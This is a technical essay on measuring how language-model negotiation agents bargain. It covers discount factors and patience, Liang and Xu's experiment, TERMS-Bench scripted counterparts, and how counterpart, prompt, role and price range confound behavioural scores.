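| Buyer | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells | Difference |
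|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 2.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | 2.68 | 0.65 |

The stronger seller bargained for almost exactly as long as the weaker one against a GPT-5-mini buyer, and for longer only against a copy of itself.

### Patience without delay

Bargaining theory defines an agent's patience by its discount factor, *δ*, rather than by the number of rounds it bargains. The discount factor is the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. At *δ* = 0.9, a gain of $100 in the next round is worth $90 now, and at *δ* = 0.4 it is worth $40.

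Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out what discounting does to alternating offers. Suppose that both sides know the size of the surplus and each other's discount factors. Let *x* be the share the seller keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share the buyer keeps when it does. The seller has to give the buyer only what the buyer could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, which is worth *δ*_B *y* now. The buyer can make the same calculation about the seller. This gives two equations:

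1 − *x* = *δ*_B *y*

1 − *y* = *δ*_S *x*

Solving them gives the share of a seller that moves first:

*x* = (1 − *δ*_B) / (1 − *δ*_B *δ*_S)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the seller gets 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53 of the surplus. If the buyer's factor falls to 0.4, the seller gets 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.94. In the laptop sale, where the seller's limit is $900 and the surplus is $300, the price would be $1,058 in the first case and $1,181 in the second.

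In both cases the buyer accepts the first offer, so the talks last one round. The buyer's impatience costs it $123 but doesn't change the number of rounds, so the count gives no information about patience.

### Patience with delay

Real haggling takes longer, partly because the two sides' limits are private. A seller that doesn't know what the buyer can pay may start high and come down to find out. In the laptop sale, even the most impatient buyer could not have accepted the opening ask of $1,400, because its limit was $1,200.

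In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied delay caused by real or pretended stubbornness. Each side states a demand and may be an obstinate type that will never take less. A flexible side can imitate the obstinate type and hope that the other gives in first. Jonathan Levin (2006), in lecture notes of the same title, compares the result to a war of attrition, in which each side mainly decides how long to hold out.

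We can calculate the rate at which each side gives in. Suppose the seller demands a share *α*_S of the surplus and the buyer demands *α*_B, and these add up to more than 1. If the buyer gives in first, it gets 1 − *α*_S. If the seller gives in first, the buyer gets *α*_B, which is *α*_B + *α*_S − 1 more. Let *r*_B be the rate per round at which the buyer's payoff loses value, and *λ*_S the rate at which the seller gives in.

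- By waiting, the buyer loses *r*_B (1 − *α*_S) per round.
- By waiting, it can expect to gain *λ*_S (*α*_B + *α*_S − 1) per round.

In equilibrium these amounts are equal. If the gain were larger, the buyer would always wait, and if it were smaller, the buyer would give in at once. Therefore

*λ*_S = *r*_B (1 − *α*_S) / (*α*_B + *α*_S − 1)

The same formula, with the subscripts swapped, gives the buyer's rate. The seller's concession rate therefore depends on the buyer's impatience, not the seller's own.

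The table shows the formula's results for three cases in which each side has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate. A loss of 5 percent per round corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95.

| Each side demands | Each side loses per round | Rate of giving in, each side | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.10 | 5 rounds |
| 60% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.5 rounds |
| 70% | 5% | 0.0375 | 13 rounds |

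The number of rounds depends on how much a pair demands as well as how patient it is. In the first two rows, the more patient pair talks longer. But the third pair is exactly as patient as the first and takes more than twice as long because it demands more.

Changing only the counterpart can also change the result. Suppose both sides demand 60 percent, the buyer loses 10 percent per round and the seller still loses 5 percent. The seller now gives in at a rate of 0.20 and the buyer at 0.10. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and in equilibrium both sides must become certain to be obstinate at the same moment. At these rates the seller would reach that point in 15 rounds and the buyer in 30. The buyer can reach it in 15 only if a flexible buyer often gives in at the start, which makes a buyer who doesn't more credible. The required probability of giving in immediately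 is 78 percent. The average length falls from 5 rounds to less than 1, although the seller's demand and patience are the same.

Abreu and Gul also prove that the delay disappears as obstinate types become rare. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment that included obstinate types. Participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, imitating those types.

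In other models, delay depends even less on the discount factor. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players earn payoffs that depend on their actions during each round of disagreement. Delay is then possible even between rational, fully informed players if they are patient enough, but its length depends only on the payoffs during disagreement. In *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, one side does not know which of two discount rates the other has.

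The log of offers can rule out some explanations for a long negotiation. If both sides keep repeating the same offers, that suggests a stalemate. If one side's early offers are beyond the other's limit, the first rounds could not have produced a sensible deal, however patient or impatient the agents were. Offers that move steadily within the zone of possible agreement are consistent with patience, but also with an agent searching for the other side's limit when delay carries no penalty.

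In the tournament, a deal at a given price was worth as much to each side in a late round as in an early one. An agent that cared only about its payoff therefore had no reason to hurry except the round limit and the risk that its counterpart would leave. As a result, the tournament doesn't test how agents trade off money against time.

### An experiment with stated discount factors

Liang and Xu's July 2026 study does contain such a test, because they told the agents what delay would cost. A seller that makes goods for $30 a unit negotiates with a buyer that resells them for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. One side proposes a contract, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the roles switch, for at most 10 rounds. Neither side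 can walk away, so they bargain until they reach a deal or run out of rounds, in which case both earn nothing.

The instructions give both discount factors to both agents, with the formula for applying them. A profit *π* agreed in round *τ* is worth

*π* × *δ*^(*τ* − 1)

At *δ* = 0.9, a deal in round 3 is worth 81 percent of the same deal in round 1.

Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself under 16 conditions, which combined two levels of demand, two choices of first proposer and four pairs of discount factors. They ran each condition 15 times per model, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The other 7,680 of the study's 9,840 negotiations paired different models or changed one feature of the design. The agreement rate of 98.9 percent and the average of 2.98 rounds both come from the main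 experiment.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's moves. In this equilibrium, buyers that propose first get a deal in round 1. When the seller proposes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round 2. The average is 1.25 rounds, less than half the number the models took.

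The delay was expensive on paper. The agents' deals captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus before discounting but only 66.2 percent after it.

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 2.68 | GPT-5-mini: 2.43 | GPT-4o-mini: 3.40 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 3.31 | Gemini 3 Flash: 3.11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.45 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 3.75 | Qwen3-32B: 3.26 | Qwen2.5-14B: 2.48 |
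| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |

Flagship models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for baseline models. Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as productive search, in which capable agents keep testing proposals instead of settling for a rough first offer. The flagship models' deals did capture more of the surplus before discounting, 98.9 percent compared with 91.0 percent.

The averages overstate the link between capability and negotiation length, partly because they leave out talks that hit the 10-round limit. The main experiment used 6,607 rounds, including 240 in the 24 failed talks, and the published average of 2.98 is (6,607 − 240) / 2,136 deals. All but one of the failures involved baseline models. Counting each failure as 10 rounds raises the baseline average from 2.75 to about 2.98 and cuts the gap with the flagships almost in half. It also raises the average for GPT-4o-mini,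 which failed to agree in 22 of its 240 negotiations, from 3.40 rounds to 4.0, making it the slowest of the nine models instead of Qwen3-Max.

More reasoning did not lead to longer search either. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.68 to 2.53. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smallest model took the most rounds, at 4.28.

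Some of the delay arose because sellers tended to open as if they faced an average buyer. Their first offers averaged 60.5 units, which was wrong for both kinds of buyer. When buyers proposed first, they asked for nearly the right quantities (77.8 and 41.6 units), yet their negotiations took about as long (2.97 rounds against 2.99). Liang and Xu attribute the delay in those cases to haggling over the price.

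### How stated patience changed the talks

The four pairs of discount factors give the most direct evidence on whether the count tracks patience.

| Buyer's *δ* | Seller's *δ* | Rounds | Benchmark rounds | Buyer's share | Benchmark share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 1.25 | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 1.25 | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 1.25 | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 1.25 | 70.9% | 91.4% |

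In the benchmark, patience affects how the money is split but not how long the talks last. Among the models, it affected both. They settled up to 0.76 rounds sooner when either side was impatient, so the round count gives some information about stated patience. But the nine models' averages differ by 1.32 rounds under the same four settings, so an observer who knew only that a negotiation took three rounds could infer little about the discount factors.

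The division of the surplus shifted in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a patient seller got 40 percent, compared with a predicted 13 percent. With the positions reversed, the patient buyer got 71 percent, compared with a predicted 91 percent. The buyer did no worse at 0.7 than at 0.9, although theory predicts that its share would fall by half.

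Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The four factors they compared (demand, first proposer, patience and capability tier) together explain 15.4 percent of the variation between deals, and patience accounts for 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points. Most of the variation is between negotiations with the same settings, or between models in the same tier.

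The comparison also leaves out the provider. Average buyer shares ranged from 40 percent for OpenAI's models to 70 percent for Alibaba's, a range about as wide as that across patience settings. Including the provider as a fifth factor would probably have reduced patience's share of the explained variation considerably. The result is still good evidence that stated patience affects the division much more than capability tier does.

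Liang and Xu ran another 540 negotiations with discounting removed from both the instructions and the payoffs. They compared these negotiations with the runs in which both discount factors were 0.9.

| | Both *δ* = 0.9 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds, all models | 3.39 | 4.02 |
| Flagship | 3.88 | 4.45 |
| Mid-tier | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| Baseline | 2.83 | 3.66 |
| Deals in round 1 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
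| Share of surplus captured, undiscounted | 95.2% | 94.9% |

The talks became longer without producing better deals. The increase ranged from 0.12 rounds for Qwen3-Max to 1.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liang and Xu call the discounting language a "tempo cue" and acknowledge that removing it simultaneously took away the payoff formula, the idea of patience and the hint that time matters. The agents may have been weighing a 10 percent loss per round, or they may have hurried because the instructions mentioned time.

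### The agent's patience and its owner's

When people bargain for themselves, their patience depends on what waiting costs them. Liang and Xu point out that delegation separates the two. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, while the firm's real cost of delay depends on things like human review and approval. The discount factor in the instructions is therefore a setting the firm can choose, and the fall from 95.4 to 66.2 percent of the surplus is what Liang and Xu describe as a stress test, not a forecast of what a firm would lose.

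They then asked whether a firm should give its agent its true discount factor. They set one side's stated discount factor to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while keeping the other side's at 0.9, and calculated what the deals were worth to a firm with a given real cost of delay.

| Firm's true *δ* | Role | Best setting on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | The true value, for all nine models |
| 0.9 | Buyer | The true value for four models, a lower one for five |
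| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, the true value for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | The true value for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Some buyers did better by appearing less patient than they were. With a patience setting of 0.7 when the true value was 0.9, GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation and GPT-5-mini gained $234. Depending on the model, the gain came from more agreements, better terms or faster deals. There can therefore be good reason for an agent's stated patience to differ from its owner's, and neither can be inferred from the number of rounds.

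The average gains that Liang and Xu report, about $75 for buyers and $18 for sellers at a true value of 0.9, are probably too high. For each model and condition, they picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gain could never be negative. With only 15 repetitions, chance would produce some gain even if the setting had no effect. A separate statistical test did show that payoffs depend on the setting. Both agents also received the stated discount factors as facts, so the experiment did not test bargaining in which the counterpart has reason to doubt a buyer's claim about its own patience, as a real one would.

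### Testing patience directly

The eBay study had to infer buyers' patience from the shipping they chose, but an evaluator can set an agent's penalty for delay and observe how the agent responds. The cleanest test uses a scripted counterpart, so that only the tested agent can react to the change.

Suppose a buyer with a limit of $1,200 faces a scripted seller that asks $1,150 and cuts its price by $50 each round until it reaches $900. The buyer knows this schedule and can only accept or wait. Its gain from accepting grows each round until the price stops falling, but discounting reduces the value of a later gain.

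| Round | Ask | Gain | Value at *δ* = 0.9 | Value at *δ* = 0.7 | Value at *δ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,150 | $50 | $50 | $50 | **$50** |
| 2 | $1,100 | $100 | $90 | $70 | $40 |
| 3 | $1,050 | $150 | $122 | **$74** | $24 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $200 | $146 | $69 | $13 |
| 5 | $950 | $250 | $164 | $60 | $6 |
| 6 | $900 | $300 | **$177** | $50 | $3 |

A buyer that applies its stated discount factor correctly should accept in round 6 at 0.9, in round 3 at 0.7 and in round 1 at 0.4. Conversely, accepting in round 3 is best only if 150*δ* is more than 100 and 200*δ* is less than 150, which puts the discount factor between 0.67 and 0.75. The number of rounds measures patience here because the evaluator has fixed everything else that could affect the count. An agent that accepts in round 3 at every stated value is ignoring how much delay reduces its payoff.

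The test should include a condition that states a cost of zero but is otherwise worded identically. Comparing it with the other conditions separates the effect of the cost from the effect of mentioning time, which Liang and Xu's no-discounting runs could not do. A condition in which only the seller pays for delay is also useful. Because the scripted seller ignores the cost and follows the same schedule, a buyer that hurries in this condition is responding to the wording or to a cost that isn't its own.

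A fee per round is easier to explain to an agent than a discount factor, but it needs a different price schedule. With equal cuts of $50, any fee below $50 makes it best to wait until the end, and any fee above $50 makes it best to accept at once. With shrinking cuts, such as $100, $70, $40 and $20, the best round in which to accept varies with the fee.

The evaluator can then let two agents bargain freely, varying one side's discount factor at a time. Here the terms each side accepts are more informative than the number of rounds, but motives other than patience can also affect the result. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave its players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness affected the outcome alongside rational calculation, and that players tended to refuse unequal offers. An agent that rejects a poor offer even though delay would sharply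 reduce its payoff may be objecting to the split, so the evaluator should repeat the same offers without discounting to see whether the agent still refuses them.

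## Separating the agent's style from its counterpart, instructions and price range

In an ordinary negotiation, an agent's opening offers and concessions depend on its style, its counterpart, its instructions, whether it is buying or selling, and the price of the item. To attribute a score to the model, an evaluator has to hold the last four constant or vary them in a known way, as in a test of patience.

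### How much the counterpart matters

In a round-robin tournament every model faces the same counterparts, so the evaluator can work out how much of the variation in a score comes from each side. Bergemann and colleagues publish their pairwise results for openings, concessions and rounds only as heatmaps, but they report surplus shares as numbers, so surplus is used here as a proxy for behaviour. The table gives the buyer's average share, in percent, of the surplus in completed deals.

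| Buyer | o3 sells | Gemini 2.5 Pro sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Gemini 2.5 Flash sells | DeepSeek-V3 sells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |
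| Average | 23.0 | 27.3 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 37.1 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each buyer's average. This gives o3 an effect of +10.1 points as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash −12.8.
2. Do the same for each seller. Buyers get 14.1 points less than average from o3 and 13.4 points more from DeepSeek-V3.
3. Predict each pairing by adding the two effects to the overall average. For o3 buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prediction is 37.1 + 10.1 − 9.7 = 37.5. The actual share is 33.4, so 4.1 points are left over.
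4. Square the buyer effects, the seller effects and the leftovers, add each group up over the 25 pairings, and divide by the total.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer model | 1,697 | 38.5% |
| Seller model | 2,640 | 59.9% |
| Particular combination (interaction) | 68 | 1.5% |

The choice of seller therefore affects a buyer's surplus more than the choice of buyer does. The interaction between them is very small, and the 4.1 points in the example are the largest residual in the table. Buyers ranked against one seller would rank almost the same against another. o3 does best against four of the five sellers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does worst against all five.

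The ranking becomes unreliable if each buyer faces a different seller, as happens when models negotiate with copies of themselves. On the diagonal of the table, where each model buys from itself, DeepSeek-V3 comes first with 48.5 percent and o3 fourth with 32.3 percent, because o3 bought from the toughest seller and DeepSeek-V3 from the easiest. Liang and Xu's main experiment and Shah and colleagues' house negotiations both used self-play, so their comparisons between models have the same problem.

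The percentages describe only these five models. If the sellers were more evenly matched, the seller's percentage would be smaller. The percentages also apply only to surplus. The same calculation on the tournament's deal rates gives 67 percent to the buyer, 12 percent to the seller and 21 percent to the combination, and chance would account for only about 4 of those 21 points. As a buyer, DeepSeek-V3 closed 98.8 percent of its feasible talks with GPT-4.1 but 87.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

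Behaviour could also depend heavily on the particular pairing of agents. In Liang and Xu's results, GPT-5.2 as seller prolonged the talks against a copy of itself but hardly at all against GPT-5-mini, and gap closure depends directly on the seller's ask. Researchers who publish a round-robin should therefore report every pairwise value for each behavioural measure.

### A counterpart with known rules

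A round-robin shows that o3 is hard to buy from, but not what o3 did to make it hard. With a scripted counterpart, the evaluator knows the rule behind each of the counterpart's offers. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, a detailed example of this approach.

The scripted side has a hidden type with three parts: a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only prices and messages. Each time the scripted side makes a new offer, it gives up this fraction of its remaining room:

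0.12 + 0.28 × urgency + stance adjustment − reaction to the agent's recent concessions

The stance adjustment is +0.10 for a conciliatory type, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. The last term makes the scripted side firmer against an agent that has been conceding quickly. The software then adds random noise to the price.

Six families of counterpart vary the strength of that reaction and the information in the messages.

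| Family | Reaction to the agent's concessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weaker | Reflect the true stance |
| Taciturn | Weaker | Neutral |
| Expressive | Stronger | Reflect the true stance |
| Strategic | Stronger | Neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with very noisy prices | Weak and noisy clues |
| Adversarial | Strongest, and 80% of types are aggressive | Always negative and pressing |

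Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rules and differ only in what they write, so if an agent does better against one than the other, it is because of how the agent responds to their messages.

Each family appears in three situations: an ordinary zone of possible agreement, a zone with an unusually urgent counterpart, and no zone. Each of the 18 combinations has 100 negotiations, for a total of 1,800. The agent buys in half of each 100 and sells in the other half, and in each role it opens half the time. Every agent faces the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same limits, hidden types and random draws.

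Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models, most of them leading models of spring 2026, and three simple programs that concede 1, 10 or 30 percent of their remaining room with each offer. The table covers the 1,200 negotiations with a zone of possible agreement. The first column counts a failed negotiation as zero surplus.

| Agent | Surplus share, all talks | Deal rate | Surplus share, deals only |
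|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 |
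| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| Program conceding 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Program conceding 10% | 0.290 | 94.5% | 0.307 |
| Program conceding 1% | 0.273 | 92.2% | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 |

The programs provide a baseline for the models' scores. Twelve models outscored all three programs, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored below all three because it failed to close almost half its deals. Among the programs, the fastest conceder earned the most, but this can't be attributed to concession speed alone because a program's surplus also depends on its rule for accepting offers. When no zone of agreement existed, twelve of the models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600.

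All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages reflected their stance than from those with neutral messages. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine models it was clearly distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain rigidly or erratically. Having two language models bargain with each other could not have isolated the effect of the messages, because the models' words and prices change together.

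The test can also distinguish an agent that misreads its counterpart from one that can't use what it knows. The researchers gave the agent correct probabilities for the counterpart's type in some runs and the type itself in others. They compared its results with those of a near-optimal policy computed from the script. When GPT-4o-mini was told the type, 98 percent of its original gap to that policy remained. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but closed its gap when it was told the type.

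The researchers sorted the agents into five styles based on their paths of offers, including "anchor-and-hold", "anchor-and-concede" and "accepter". The most useful result for behavioural measures is that each agent's style varied much less across the six families than styles varied between agents, and no agent changed category. This is good evidence that a bargaining style can belong to a model and not just to a pairing. However, every model had the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that the style would stay the same under different instructions.

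### What a script leaves out

TERMS-Bench does not allow either side to retract a concession. A seller that has asked $1,150 may repeat that price or lower it, but not return to $1,250. The test therefore can't measure how often an agent would go back on an offer if allowed to.

Language models may retract offers often. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026), a 20-billion-parameter model played a freight broker, who hires trucking companies (carriers) to move goods. With no rule against it, the model retracted an offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average. The broker's target price changed once during each negotiation, which encouraged retractions. But one change can force at most one retraction from a broker whose offers otherwise only rise, so it is unlikely to explain most of them.

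The script also doesn't directly penalize an extreme opening offer, whereas some people walk away when they receive one. With a maximum of 10 rounds, the scripted side can't leave before round 5, and from then on it leaves only if the agent's offer is beyond its price limit. If public prices run from $0 to $2,000, a buyer that bids $200 below the seller's limit faces no risk of the seller leaving in round 4 and an 18 percent risk in round 5. The benchmark can still compare how extreme agents' opening offers are, but it is a poor guide to how extreme they should be.

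A practical design uses scripted counterparts to identify which behaviour is the agent's own, and a round-robin to test whether that behaviour persists against opponents that don't follow a formula.

### Instructions

The tournament's system prompt, which each model reads before bargaining, recommends aggressive opening offers and tapered concessions, both of which are behaviours being measured. A seller that asks for three times its reservation price is therefore partly following instructions.

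The comparison is fair because all five models read the same advice, but it shows only how they bargain when told to be aggressive. A model with a modest opening ratio might be naturally cautious, or it might follow the advice less closely. An invented example shows how differences in following the advice could reverse a ranking.

| Seller | Opening ratio with advice | Opening ratio without advice |
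|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Seller A opens more boldly than Seller B under the tournament's conditions, but only because it responds strongly to the advice. If a firm deployed both with a plain prompt, B would open more boldly.

Bergemann and colleagues did not report runs without the advice, and such runs would be easy to add. Four versions of the prompt would be enough to start with:

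- the original prompt
- the same prompt with neutral text of similar length in place of all the strategy advice
- a version that omits only the advice on opening offers
- a version that advises a moderate opening

The limits, the payoff formula and the rules for making offers should stay the same in all four versions. Each version needs several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The second version gives the model's default style, and comparing it with the first shows how much the advice matters. The third shows whether advice on concessions alone also changes the opening offer.

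The same problem affects other studies. The freight broker had instructions to start near the minimum rate, concede gradually, and concede "more aggressively" as the deadline approached. If its offers rose steeply in the last rounds, a concession curve fitted to them would largely reflect the prompt. Any effect of a discount factor stated in the instructions is also a prompt effect.

### Buying and selling

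An average over both roles can hide an agent's style completely. These are the tournament's concession fractions:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer and faster than any other seller, yet its average equals DeepSeek-V3's, which barely changed between roles. Reports should give the two roles separately.

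Even then, the difference between a model's two scores reflects more than its role, because in the tournament the seller always opened and its limit came from a different price range than the buyer's. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the sellers' larger share of the surplus to the advantage of moving first. They add that o3 amplifies this advantage, since it kept 67.7 percent of the surplus as a seller against itself, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 51.5 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, kept 70.2 percent against itself, so a lopsided split in self-play may come from a weak buyer as easily as from a strong seller.

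Separating the effect of the agent's role from the effect of who opens requires the buyer to start half the negotiations in each role, as in TERMS-Bench. Setting the buyer's and seller's price limits symmetrically around a reference price would remove the other difference between the roles.

### The price range

Dividing by a price or a limit puts cheap and expensive items on one scale, but an agent may still bargain differently over them. Bergemann and colleagues therefore split the feasible listings into five equal groups by the buyer's limit. The table gives each buyer's surplus share in each group, in percent, from the lowest limits to the highest.

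| Buyer | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.1 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.7 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 29.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of the surplus rises steadily from 17 to 30 percent, while o3's stays between 44 and 50 percent. The paper attributes the rise to the wider bargaining zones of buyers with higher limits, where the same mistake reduces a buyer's share by less. Overpaying by $20 lowers the share by 40 percentage points if the zone is $50 wide, but by only 4 if it is $500 wide. A weak buyer can therefore appear to improve without bargaining any differently.

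The paper also concludes that strong models are consistent across prices because they scale their openings and concessions to the item's value, but the evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-V3, a middling buyer, varies by 6.4 points across the fifths, almost the same as o3's 6.1, and the most consistent seller is GPT-4.1, not o3. The published breakdowns by fifth cover surplus, deal rates and broken limits but not openings or concessions, so they don't show whether any model scaled its offers.

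o3's steady average also hides large changes against individual sellers. From the lowest fifth to the highest, its share rose from 53.7 to 65.2 percent when it bought from DeepSeek-V3 and fell from 59.7 to 45.4 percent when it bought from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's own average rise as a buyer came from its talks with DeepSeek-V3, where its share went from 19.0 to 48.8 percent. The effect of price, like the effect of skill, belongs partly to the counterpart.

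The paper's methods section describes fifths based on the item's reference price, but the results use fifths based on each side's reservation price. A buyer with a $300 limit might want a $280 phone or a $1,500 laptop they can't afford. Sorting the listings by reference price and, separately, by the width of the zone relative to that price would distinguish an expensive item from a generous budget.

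A cleaner test is to multiply every price in one negotiation by the same number. The laptop sale could run with limits of $900 and $1,200, then with $90 and $120 for a cheaper item, then with $9,000 and $12,000 for a more expensive one. The opening ratio and concession fraction would stay the same for an agent that bargains in proportion to value, but would change for one that bargains in round dollar amounts.

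The same paper's training experiments show that a model's sensitivity to price can change while the listings and counterpart stay the same. As a buyer facing o3-mini, the small open model Qwen3-8B took only 1.8 percent of the surplus in the lowest fifth. After training on example negotiations, it took 31.5 percent, and the difference between its best and worst fifths shrank from 24.5 points to 8.8.

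Rankings seem to change less than scores do when the price range changes. Zhang and colleagues retested 11 of their models with prices from Amazon, which made the zone about ten times narrower relative to the public price range. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.90, but the better models tended to gain surplus and the weaker ones to lose it.

### Checking the measures on agents with known settings

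Before trusting a measure on a language model, an evaluator can test whether the measure recovers the known settings of a program. TERMS-Bench suits this test because its script uses the concession fraction directly. A neutral counterpart with an urgency of 0.5 has a default fraction of 0.12 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.26 if the agent has not recently conceded.

With the noise switched off, a scripted seller with a $900 limit that opened at $1,400 would then ask $1,270, $1,173.80 and $1,102.61. Common errors in the analysis produce recognisable wrong answers:

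| What the software does | Mean it reports |
|---|---|
| Divides each cut by the remaining room (correct) | 0.26 |
| Divides each cut by the initial room | 0.20 |
| Counts each of the buyer's turns as a seller's step of zero | 0.13 |
| Divides each cut by the current price | 0.08 |

The evaluator should next vary the script's settings. A conciliatory seller should score 0.36 and an aggressive one 0.16, and a measure that can't separate them won't separate language models either. The buyer should repeat the same offer throughout these tests so that it doesn't trigger the script's reaction to concessions. That reaction can be strong in a normal negotiation. For example, an aggressive Expressive seller with an urgency of 0.5 stops conceding altogether against a buyer that has been conceding a tenth of the public price range per offer. When the buyer does concede, the evaluator should compare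 the score with the fraction the script used at each step, which can be logged, rather than with 0.26.

The measure is biased when the noise is switched on. The Stochastic family's noise has a standard deviation of 8 percent of the public price range, or $160 if the range is $2,000 wide. Because the scripted seller can't retract a concession, a random rise in its price becomes a repeated offer with a score of 0, while most random cuts count in full. With $500 of room left, the expected score is about 0.30 instead of 0.26, and with $200 left it is 0.39. The evaluator would conclude that the seller softens near its limit, although the seller's setting never changed.

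As a different check, Nguyen and colleagues wrote each of the freight study's five carrier personalities as both a script and a prompt for a language model. The prompts specified an exact opening offer, expressed here as a share of the price range above the carrier's cost. Both versions negotiated with the same formula-driven broker.

| Personality | Opening set in prompt | Opening observed | Deal rate, script | Deal rate, language model |
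|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.30 | 0.300 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.60 | 0.557 | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Deadline exploiter | 0.70 | 0.700 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Anchoring | 0.95 | 0.950 | 24.4% | 63.0% |
| Hardliner | 0.90 | 0.900 | 4.4% | 52.9% |

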